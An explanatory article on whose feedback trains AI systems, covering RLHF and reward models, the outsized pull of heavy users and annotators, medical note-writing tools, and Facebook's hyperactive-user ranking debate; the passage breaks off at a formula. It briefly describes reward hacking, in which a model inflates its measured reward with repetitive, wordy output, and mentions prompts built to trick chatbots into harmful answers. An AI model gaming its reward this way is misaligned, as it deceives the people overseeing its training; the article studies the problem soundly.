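# Whose feedback trains AI systems: annotators, frontline workers and heavy users as stand-ins for end users

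## How does human feedback become a training signal, and who supplies it?

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, usually first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it with feedback, meaning records of which outputs people preferred, corrected or ignored. The systems that pick posts for a social feed or films for a streaming site also use feedback, mostly what their users click and watch. Any record of human or automatic judgement that developers use to change a model's behaviour is a training signal. Much of this signal comes from a fairly small set of people: paid graders, staff who use a tool while serving someone else, and unusually active users. The people a system is meant to serve may judge it differently or have no chance to judge it.

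In hospitals, for example, Microsoft's Dragon Copilot drafts entries for a patient's chart from a bedside recording. According to Microsoft's *Overview of the Dragon Copilot experience for nurses*, the nurse obtains the patient's consent, speaks observations aloud during the visit, then reviews, edits and files the drafted entries. Advocate Health, an American hospital group, started with about 130 nurses and nurse technicians at two facilities, and HealthTech (2026) reported that another 450 nurses would have such tools by summer 2026. Before a new feature reaches nurses, other people grade its drafts. At Microsoft, an internal team led by nurses does this; a company without nurses on its staff might pay a contractor.

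The graders influence what Microsoft releases. The nurse's corrections also count, but Microsoft does not take them all at face value. Writing for the company in *Why nursing needs a different kind of AI*, Novick (2026) explains that corrections often reflect hindsight or personal preference rather than a mistake by the model. Microsoft therefore looks for patterns in the corrections and uses them to calibrate the tool for a hospital, a department or a single nurse. Novick does not specify whether calibration includes retraining. The patient has the most to lose from a wrong entry about a wound or a transfusion, yet the routine does not include having the patient check the note. A patient's objection can reach the developer only if a nurse notices the error and fixes it.

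### From a choice between two answers to a changed model

The standard way to train chatbots on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it in three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Good answers are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness, no single answer is correct. Most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so in the next stage people compare answers.

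Liu and colleagues borrow an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built for *The PRISM Alignment Project* (2024). Models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was true as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the longer answer. That choice is one data point, and the comparison alone doesn't show whether it reflects the correct name, the caveat or simply the length.

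Thousands of such choices go into a reward model, a model that developers train on human judgements to predict how highly a person would rate an output. In practice it is often a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number, the score. The usual bridge between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

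Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose (w for winner) and $y_l$ is the one the annotator rejected (l for loser). The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ given prompt $x$. The score of an answer is $r(x,y)$, and $e$ is about 2.718. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Each additional point multiplies the odds by $e$.

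Predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

To fit the reward model, developers search for the scoring function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $n$ comparisons, they maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

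where $i$ numbers the comparisons. Every comparison has the same weight in this sum, whoever made it, so people who contribute more comparisons have more pull on the scores.

The formula also has no term for the annotator. As Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all annotators form preferences in the same way, when they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. If developers ignore these differences, the scores can diverge from the judgements of the target population, the people the training signal is supposed to represent. One fix multiplies the score difference by a number $\beta$ for each annotator. A large $\beta$ means that the annotator's choices follow the scores closely, and a $\beta$ near zero means that they are almost random. This helps with carelessness but less with honest disagreement, because there is still only one set of scores, and a person with steady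 but unusual tastes can look much like a careless one. Other methods fit separate scores for individuals or groups, which leaves developers to decide whose scores to use when training the finished model.

In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

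$\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference copy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference copy, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

At this point the reward model scores the answers in place of the annotators, so no human needs to read them. Its mistakes matter more than before, because training pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers, including answers unlike anything the annotators saw. A reward model can predict old comparisons well and still overrate some unusual kind of answer, which the language model will then learn to produce. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues give repetitive and overly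 wordy text as typical symptoms. The penalty on movement limits the damage but does not correct the reward model's errors.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. The best-known method for doing this, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it depends just as much on who made the choices.

### Clicks, stars and edits

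Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a comparison or a star score. Implicit feedback is behaviour that developers treat as a rating, such as a click, an accepted edit or a repeated question. Recommender systems, which choose posts, videos or products for each visitor, used both kinds long before chatbots did.

A common textbook method for learning from star ratings gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions come close to the ratings people gave, and the system then recommends unseen items with high predicted ratings. Two users who rated the same films alike end up with similar lists, so one person's ratings shape what a stranger sees. Recommendations for a user who rates very little depend heavily on the ratings of those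 who rate a lot.

Few people bother to leave stars, while everyone who opens a feed leaves a trail of behaviour. A typical feed system keeps a log of what it displayed and what each person did next, and from this log it learns to predict the probability of a click, a share or a long viewing. The company assigns a weight to each action and ranks posts by the weighted sum, for instance

$$\text{score} = w_1 P(\text{click}) + w_2 P(\text{share}) + w_3 P(\text{long view})$$

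where the $w$'s are the weights. People react to the new ranking, their reactions enter the log, and training continues from there. So the users' behaviour is only part of the signal; the company's choice of weights is a judgement too. The behaviour itself is hard to read. A click may come from interest, irritation or a slip of the thumb, and a missing click may mean only that the person never scrolled that far.

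Medical note-writing tools collect both sorts of feedback. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, describes how this works at Abridge, whose software drafts notes from recorded visits. Before a release, licensed clinicians compare drafts from the current and candidate systems side by side, without knowing which is which. The new version then goes to a small group of specially trained early adopters, and Abridge widens the release only once it is satisfied that the version serves them better. Throughout, users can rate a note from one to five stars, and the software records every edit they make before signing. Over three months, English-language visits averaged 4.3 stars. For Spanish-language visits, the average rose from 3.7 in February to 4.1 in the latest month. The ratings come from the clinicians who edit the notes, so Abridge cannot learn from them whether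 a Spanish-speaking patient would find the note accurate.

Edits can mislead a model, even though they look like the better signal because a professional has corrected the text line by line. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 visits from a deployed note-writing product and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change with no support in the model's inputs. A clinician may know a recent laboratory result, or remember an unrecorded conversation, and properly add it to the note. A model trained on the corrected note learns to state laboratory results it has never received.

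Since real edits of this kind are not public, Jeong and colleagues simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries, drawing the added details from summaries that clinicians had written. Training three small open models on the raw edits made them all cover more of what clinicians would include, but also made them less faithful to the patient records. Nurse practitioners compared outputs for ten hospital admissions and found the original model's output better supported by the records in eight. After the researchers removed the unsupported edits from the training data, the trained model did as well as the original or better in nine of the ten. The sample was small and the edits were partly artificial, but automatic measures of faithfulness showed the same pattern. Using a frontline expert's corrections therefore also required deciding which ones a model could learn from.

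### The people between a system and its end users

An end user is the person a system is meant to serve, whether or not that person operates it or leaves feedback. An intermediary is anyone whose judgements or behaviour stand in for those of end users in the training signal. Annotators are intermediaries whom companies pay to write, compare or grade outputs. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes workers from data work platforms who choose between outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. A frontline worker, such as a nurse or a call-centre agent, uses a system while serving someone else.

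Power users are far more active than typical users, so they leave far more data. They are end users, but they also become intermediaries when their data shapes what everyone else gets. Feedback from volunteers and crowdworkers can be just as concentrated. Kirk and colleagues observed in 2024 that a few very active contributors from particular crowdwork or technology communities had created most of the data in several earlier feedback datasets.

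The same person can be both an end user and an intermediary. Microsoft sells Dragon Copilot partly to relieve nurses of paperwork, so a nurse is an end user who saves time and an intermediary for the patient whose chart the tool fills in. Similarly, a programmer is the end user of a coding tool and an intermediary for the people who will run the program.

| Setting | Who gives the feedback | Who pays them | Who bears the result |
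|---|---|---|---|
| Social feed | Users, through clicks, shares and viewing time | Nobody | Everyone who reads the feed, including people who seldom react |
| Chatbot | Annotators; users who rate answers or let the company train on their chats | Data work platforms and vendors pay annotators; nobody pays users | The person who asked, and anyone affected by what that person does with the answer |
| Coding tool | Programmers whose sessions the company may use; professionals who create sample work | Employers often pay the programmers, though not for feedback; the developer or a vendor pays the professionals | The programmer, colleagues who maintain the code, and people who use the software |
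| Clinic | Nurses and doctors, through edits and ratings; clinicians who grade drafts | The hospital pays its staff; the developer pays its own reviewers | The patient, and the clinician who signs the note |

### Human feedback in 2026

Developers now use two other sources of reward alongside human comparisons. For mathematics and programming, software can often check whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. For other tasks, developers can have another language model compare the responses. Liu and colleagues report evidence that such AI feedback can match human feedback on summarising and dialogue at a much lower cost. The grading model's biases then enter the training signal, so many developers keep some human judgements as a reference. Liu and colleagues regard automatically checked rewards as a complement to RLHF, not a replacement, because a test of correctness usually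 leaves out tone, helpfulness and safety.

For tasks that no program can check, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria by which a grader, often another model, assesses an output. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics as the reward in medicine and science. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, its best version achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over a common method in which a grading model simply rates the answer on a scale. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. A model that improves on this test has therefore moved closer to what those physicians thought a good answer should contain. Their views may well be a better guide than patients' own ratings to whether a drug dose is right,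 but a worse guide to whether the explanation made sense.

Expert rubrics are expensive, so models now write many of them, often starting from material that reflects human judgement. Chen and colleagues describe methods that derive criteria from reference answers, professional documents, or the differences between preferred and rejected responses. In other projects, experts revise rubrics drafted by a model. A poor rubric can do harm because a grader will apply misguided criteria as consistently as sound ones.

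Companies' disclosures confirm that people still contribute to training data in several ways. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning, chats and coding sessions from users who press a feedback button or otherwise give permission, and possibly data from employees' use of internal models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' privacy settings. OpenAI and its vendors also created training data, some of it with experienced professionals whose examples represent real office work. Google (2026) lists human-preference data for Gemini, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model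 Card* adds data from users of Google's products.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses how many annotators it uses or what fraction of its training feedback comes from each group. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, suggests that this vagueness is common. The lab graded 38 of the 39 public summaries it found, mostly at C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. An outsider can learn from such a summary that annotators, professionals and ordinary users all contributed to a model, but not whose judgement counted most.

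## Why does a model learn the habits of whoever gives the most feedback?

Standard training gives every judgement the same weight, so someone who rates forty answers has forty times as much influence as someone who rates one. Raters also can judge only what they notice, and they tend to apply whatever standard earns them a reward, such as pay or a better tool. Optimisation, the last stage of training, then amplifies any bias in the pooled judgements. These four mechanisms need separate treatment because fixing one may not fix the others.

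### Fifty heavy users and 950 light ones

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says that many preference judgements come from a small pool of annotators, who are sometimes part of the developer's own organisation. To see the effect of such concentration, suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users and two ways of answering a common question, A and B. Fifty heavy users leave 40 ratings each, while the other 950 leave 475 ratings between them. Heavy users prefer A 80% of the time, and light users prefer it 30% of the time.

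| | Users | Ratings | Share of ratings | Preference for A | Expected ratings for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 50 | 2,000 | 81% | 80% | 1,600 |
| Light | 950 | 475 | 19% | 30% | 142.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,475 | 100% | 32.5% of users | 1,742.5 (70% of ratings) |

A wins 70% of the time in the ratings, but if the developer asked every user once, it would win only 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 30% = 32.5% of the time.

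The Bradley-Terry model turns these percentages into scores. Let $d$ be A's score minus B's, and $p$ the share of ratings that favour A. Fitting the model means choosing $d$ to maximise

$$p \log \sigma(d) + (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The slope of this expression is $p - \sigma(d)$, which is zero when the predicted probability $\sigma(d)$ equals the observed share $p$. Solving for $d$ gives the logarithm of the odds:

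$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the ratings, $d = \log(0.704/0.296) = +0.87$. For the users, it would be $\log(0.325/0.675) = -0.73$. The reward model fits its data perfectly but ranks the two answers in the wrong order for these users.

If $s$ is the heavy users' share of all the feedback, A wins $0.8s + 0.3(1-s)$ of the ratings, which exceeds one half when $s$ exceeds 40%. With the light users' 475 ratings unchanged, seven ratings from each heavy user, rather than forty, would be enough to put A ahead.

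Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, proved a general link between feedback share and influence. They found that, on average, pooled RLHF leaves each person exactly as well off as a lottery that picks one labeller for each query and follows that labeller's choice. Each labeller's chance of being picked is proportional to the number of labels they gave on that query. In the example, a heavy user would decide 81% of the time. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers, and that training queries resemble those in use. It also leaves out the enlargement that comes with further optimisation.

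The heavy users could still be right. If A gives the correct dose of a drug and the heavy users are pharmacists, the 70% is a better guide than the 32.5%. But the training procedure would give their feedback the same weight if they were enthusiasts with time to spare.

### Why more ratings do not help

If the ratings were independent of one another, 2,475 of them would give an estimate of 70.4% for A's share, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Collecting a hundred times as many from the same people in the same proportions would narrow that margin to about 0.2 points. The gap between 70.4% and 32.5% would remain, so the developer would have a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

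Survey researchers call this the big data paradox. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined a survey on Facebook that drew about 250,000 responses a week in early 2021. By the end of May, its estimate of vaccine uptake among American adults was 70%, while the official figure was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021). *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* includes two surveys from India, and the larger, with a median of 25,000 responses, had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for the smaller, which had 2,700 responses.

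Meng (2018) named the paradox in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* and calculated how much information such samples lose. In data on the 2016 US presidential election, a very large sample could be worth no more than a simple random sample of about 400 people, a 99.98% loss in effective sample size. Meng summarized the problem as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Feedback logs can mislead in the same way because people choose whether to leave a rating.

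### What raters notice and what earns them a reward

Even a perfectly representative group of raters can teach a model the wrong thing if most of them miss an error. Suppose one of two answers about a medicine reads more smoothly but gives the wrong dose. One rater in ten spots the error and always rejects that answer, while the others pick it 70% of the time. The wrong answer wins 63% of comparisons, and hiring more raters of the same kind won't change that. Nearly three raters in ten would have to spot the error for the correct answer to win half the comparisons. A single reliability score for each rater may not reveal this problem, because the same annotator can be highly reliable on some prompts and much less reliable on others, as Liu and colleagues note.

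Raters can also have information that the model lacks, like the clinicians who added unrecorded laboratory results to their notes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not in the reward model's input. A rater's identity, income and instructions can be hidden context.

Instructions matter because they define what counts as good work. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured their effect with a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, with nothing in its input to indicate which standard a rater had applied. They tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a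 harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. But the harmlessness model agreed with human choices about helpfulness only 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

Ordinary users get no such instructions, but the design of a feedback form makes some judgements easier to give than others. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) cites Cooper and Zafiroglu's analysis of survey results on ChatGPT's feedback interface. They concluded that the interface encourages simple, frequent ratings of performance and discourages collective input and discussion among users. A user has no quick way to report that a pleasant answer led to a bad decision a week later.

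### How optimisation turns 70% into 99%

The last stage of RLHF balances high scores against the penalty for leaving the starting model. As Liu and colleagues show, this trade-off has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", and $\tau$ is again the strength of the penalty. With only two possible answers, dividing A's probability by B's gives

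$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times e^{\,(r_A - r_B)/\tau}$$

In the example of 1,000 users, the score gap is 0.87. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and the penalty strength is 0.2, the exponent is 0.87/0.2, or about 4.3, and the odds become roughly 76 to 1 in favor of A. The trained model therefore gives A about 99% of the time. If every user had counted once, the gap would have been −0.73, and the model would have given A only 2.5% of the time.

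The score gap is the logarithm of the odds in the ratings, so dividing it by 0.2 raises those odds to the fifth power. At a penalty strength of 1, the output would match the ratings at 70%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same relationship and finds that developers typically use strengths between 0.01 and 0.1, which raise the odds to powers of 10 to 100. At 0.1, a preference that 80% of raters share appears in 99.9999% of outputs. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty, the model gives only the majority's answer.

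The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave A only 1% of the time, the same training would raise A to about 43%. The formula describes the endpoint of training, so a run that stops early may produce only part of this shift. Still, at ordinary settings, a modest preference in the ratings can lead the model to give the preferred answer nearly every time.

Representative feedback doesn't prevent this. In the version where every user counts once, almost a third of preferences favour A, yet the model hardly ever gives it. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, so that developers can set how varied the outputs are separately from how close they stay to the starting model. With the right setting, outputs match the shares of opinion in the population, apart from the influence of the starting model. In their experiments, though, the method worked best between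 the usual setting and full proportionality.

There is also a good argument for enlarging the majority's lead somewhat. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Where it is, favouring the majority reduces the error. But you can't tell from pooled comparisons alone whether a 70–30 split comes from carelessness or from real disagreement.

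### Three answers and the Borda count

With two answers, pooled training favours the one that wins more ratings. With three or more, the result can be less intuitive. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people differ in ways the data do not record, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average success against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

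Suppose 100 raters compare every pair among three answers. Sixty rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and forty rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although majorities prefer A to B and A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. B leads because it easily beats C. Without C, A would beat B 60 to 40. The rankings of raters who compare more pairs also count more often in these averages.

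The sixty raters who favour A could make it win by falsely ranking C above B. B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A on top with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators who care about the finished model a reason to misstate their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such incentive in their setting when labellers choose consistently. The two results are compatible because the model in that setting answers in proportion to the labels instead of always picking the top-scoring answer.

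The ranking also depends on which answers the developer shows raters, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising the frequency of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The paper reports the same sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. The Borda count put the third of four options first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. A slightly different mix of comparisons changed the winner.

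### How much average welfare can pooling lose?

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose the information annoys each of 80 richer students by one unit and benefits each of 20 poorer students by 20 units. Mentioning the grant would produce a net gain of 320 units, but 80 of the 100 students would prefer an answer that leaves it out.

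Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that counting how strongly people feel could be dangerous, because it could mean catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences. In any case, they proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the highest average utility.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large the loss can be. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a training method delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half of it. Researchers have long used this measure to compare voting rules, and *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) traces it to work by Procaccia and Rosenschein in 2006.

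Gölz and colleagues give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A number $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow those utilities. At $\beta = 5$, a user picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

however many users take part. This comes to about 1.1 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. More consistent raters make the problem worse, which seems backwards at first. The reason is that a hesitant rater gives some indication of how strongly they feel: they waver over small differences and rarely over large ones. A perfectly consistent rater always picks the favourite, so a trivial preference looks the same as a vital one.

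A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this lower limit by searching for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. If the developer doesn't restrict how far the model may move from its starting point, standard RLHF has a worst-case distortion of at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, roughly twice the lower limit. With that restriction, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without bound if the developer chooses the comparison pairs badly.

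The exponential case shows how a tiny group can determine what a model learns. Most users love answer C, get a little value from A and none from B. A very small minority values only B. Nearly all comparisons are between C and either A or B, and C usually wins, but the minority's votes give B slightly more wins than A, so B scores higher than A. If the starting model almost never produces C and the penalty keeps it that way, training moves the model toward B, even though B is worthless to nearly everyone and most users would get some value from A.

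Real populations may not resemble these worst cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several ways of combining preferences, using real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Pooled RLHF approaches a labeller lottery when labellers are consistent and contribute equally, and this lottery lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare on average. But among 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, pooled RLHF left some worse off than a model that chose at random would have.

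### When the problem disappears

If heavy and light users want the same thing, it doesn't matter who leaves more ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that even when users disagree, pooling their ratings ranks answers by average utility, as long as individual differences act like random noise of the same kind for every answer.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, offer some evidence on where agreement is likely. They asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs, then compared the estimates with a reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. Three people's guesses are a weak stand-in for a population, but it makes sense that the correlation would be higher for a sum than for a condolence letter, which can be written well in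 many ways.

The conflict can also disappear if the model can tell the groups apart and answer them differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a simple case in which half the users value only the first of two answers and half value only the second. Any single policy yields an average utility of one half, while a model that recognises the groups can reach 1. The paper also presents a training method for overlapping groups and shows that a group's distortion approaches 1 when its members share a favourite answer that the model is free to give. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

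For the 1,000 users, telling heavy users from light users helps only a little. Giving everyone A matches a user's preference 32.5% of the time, and giving everyone B does so 67.5% of the time. Giving A to heavy users and B to light users raises this only to 70.5%. Most of the improvement comes from counting each user equally, which the developer could do by weighting the ratings.

Both remedies require some record of who gave which judgement. Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal average utility across types of users, but found that just knowing which two judgements came from the same person allows a useful correction. Without such a record, a developer can still look for signs of a hidden split. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the answers accounted for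 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two.

Agreement among raters doesn't help if they all miss the same error, such as a wrong dose. A model also can't learn to serve a group that leaves no feedback.

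## What happened when recommender systems learned from their most active users?

Recommender systems were giving heavy users extra influence long before chatbots became popular. According to Facebook's *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), the number of people who reacted to, commented on or shared a post helped determine how high it appeared in News Feed, each user's stream of posts. People who respond to more posts add to more of these counts, and those who only read are left out. Active users also supply more of the examples from which a ranking system learns to predict what people will do next.

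A small share of users produces most engagement. Hindman, Lubin and Davis (2022), in *Facebook Has a Superuser-Supremacy Problem*, studied public behaviour on the 500 American Facebook pages with the most engagement. Among 52 million users, the most active 3% made 52% of the likes, shares, reactions and comments, according to The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*. On average, they interacted about 35 times as often as the other 97%. Activity among friends may be less concentrated than activity on these very popular public pages. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with participants from seven large platforms, also reports that a small fraction of users commonly accounts for most engagement.

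Personalisation limits the effect, except for new and occasional users, because a feed also draws on each reader's own history.

### Facebook's "Sparing Sharing" proposal

Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* that Facebook staff tried to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Under the company's engagement-based measures, a user who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items had more influence than one who interacted with 15.

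In a 2016 internal presentation, Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, and that a subset of hyperactive users had disproportionate influence there. She also reported that Facebook's recommendation tools were responsible for 64% of all joins to extremist groups.

In January 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had led work on Netflix's recommendation system, took over the team that dealt with fake news, spam and similar problems in Facebook's News Feed. Staff found that a small group of hyperpartisan users caused a disproportionate share of these problems. Hyperactive accounts were far more partisan on average than normal ones and more likely to behave suspiciously. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were bots or were run by people working in shifts.

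Uribe's team championed a change called Sparing Sharing, which would have reduced the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. Content popular on the far right and far left would have lost the most reach, and middle-of-the-road users would have gained influence. Facebook's data scientists also thought the change would help against coordinated manipulation like Russia's attempt during the 2016 American election. This seems plausible, because a manipulator would need more accounts to achieve the same effect. In *Political communication on social media*, Papakyriakopoulos, Medina Serrano and Hegelich (2020) showed in simulated political networks that strategically placed hyperactive users could change the output of trained recommendation algorithms.

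Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, and other senior executives objected. People familiar with the discussion said Kaplan asked the team to imagine a Girl Scout troop whose members became super-sharers to promote their cookies, and argued that limiting their reach would be unfair. Kaplan later told the Journal that he didn't remember using this example but had been concerned about publishers with enthusiastic followings.

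Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, heard both sides in a short meeting and approved the change but cut its weighting by 80%. He also asked the team not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left within the year. Horwitz and Seetharaman do not report how much the weakened version changed people's feeds.

Kaplan had a point, since people may react often because they care a lot, and a system that counts everyone equally discards that information. But activity also reflects spare time, habit and sometimes automation, and a raw count doesn't distinguish enthusiastic scouts from bots. Changes were also politically difficult because Facebook's staff had found more far-right than far-left accounts and publishers in the United States, so even a rule against clickbait affected conservative content more. Uribe acknowledged that proposals like Sparing Sharing had this effect in the United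 States but said they had the opposite effect in other countries.

In June 2017 Facebook announced a narrower measure. Mosseri (2017), in *Showing More Informative Links in News Feed*, wrote that a tiny group of people shared vast numbers of public posts every day, and that their links tended to include clickbait, sensationalism and misinformation. Facebook would lower the ranking of links that these people shared more often than ordinary users did. The change applied to individual articles, not to photos, videos, status updates or whole websites. Fortune's *Facebook Is Changing Its News Feed Algorithm Again* (2017) put the threshold at more than 50 posts a day. It also gives a figure of 0.1% for the people affected, but it is unclear whether this means 0.1% of all users or of those who post that often.

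Facebook justified this measure by the quality of the links, treating heavy sharing as evidence that a link was bad. That is a different reason from wanting to give less active users more say. Concern for quality alone would not justify discounting a heavy user who shared good articles, even if that person's tastes were crowding out everyone else's.

### The ratings people never leave

Reducing heavy users' influence doesn't reveal what silent users want, so Facebook asked thousands of people every day to rate their experience. Blank and Xu report in *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* that people wanted to see some stories they neither liked nor commented on, such as articles about a serious current event or sad news from a friend. Facebook therefore began to count the time people spent reading a post. It later added a prediction of how long they would spend on an article after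 clicking, with a limit so that long articles would not gain an unfair advantage. Silent readers could now influence the ranking, although people who spent more time on Facebook still produced more data.

Statisticians call such feedback "missing not at random", meaning that how likely a rating is to be missing depends on what the rating would have been. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey that tested this by comparing people's ratings of randomly selected items with ratings of items people had chosen for themselves. People tended to choose items they liked, and they were more likely to rate items they found especially good or bad.

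Suppose 1,000 people watch a film, of whom 200 love it and 800 find it ordinary. If half of the first group and 5% of the second leave a rating, the system receives 100 enthusiastic ratings and 40 lukewarm ones. Among raters, 71% love the film, compared with 20% of viewers. The general relationship is

$$P(r \mid \text{rated}) = \frac{P(\text{rated} \mid r)\,P(r)}{P(\text{rated})}$$

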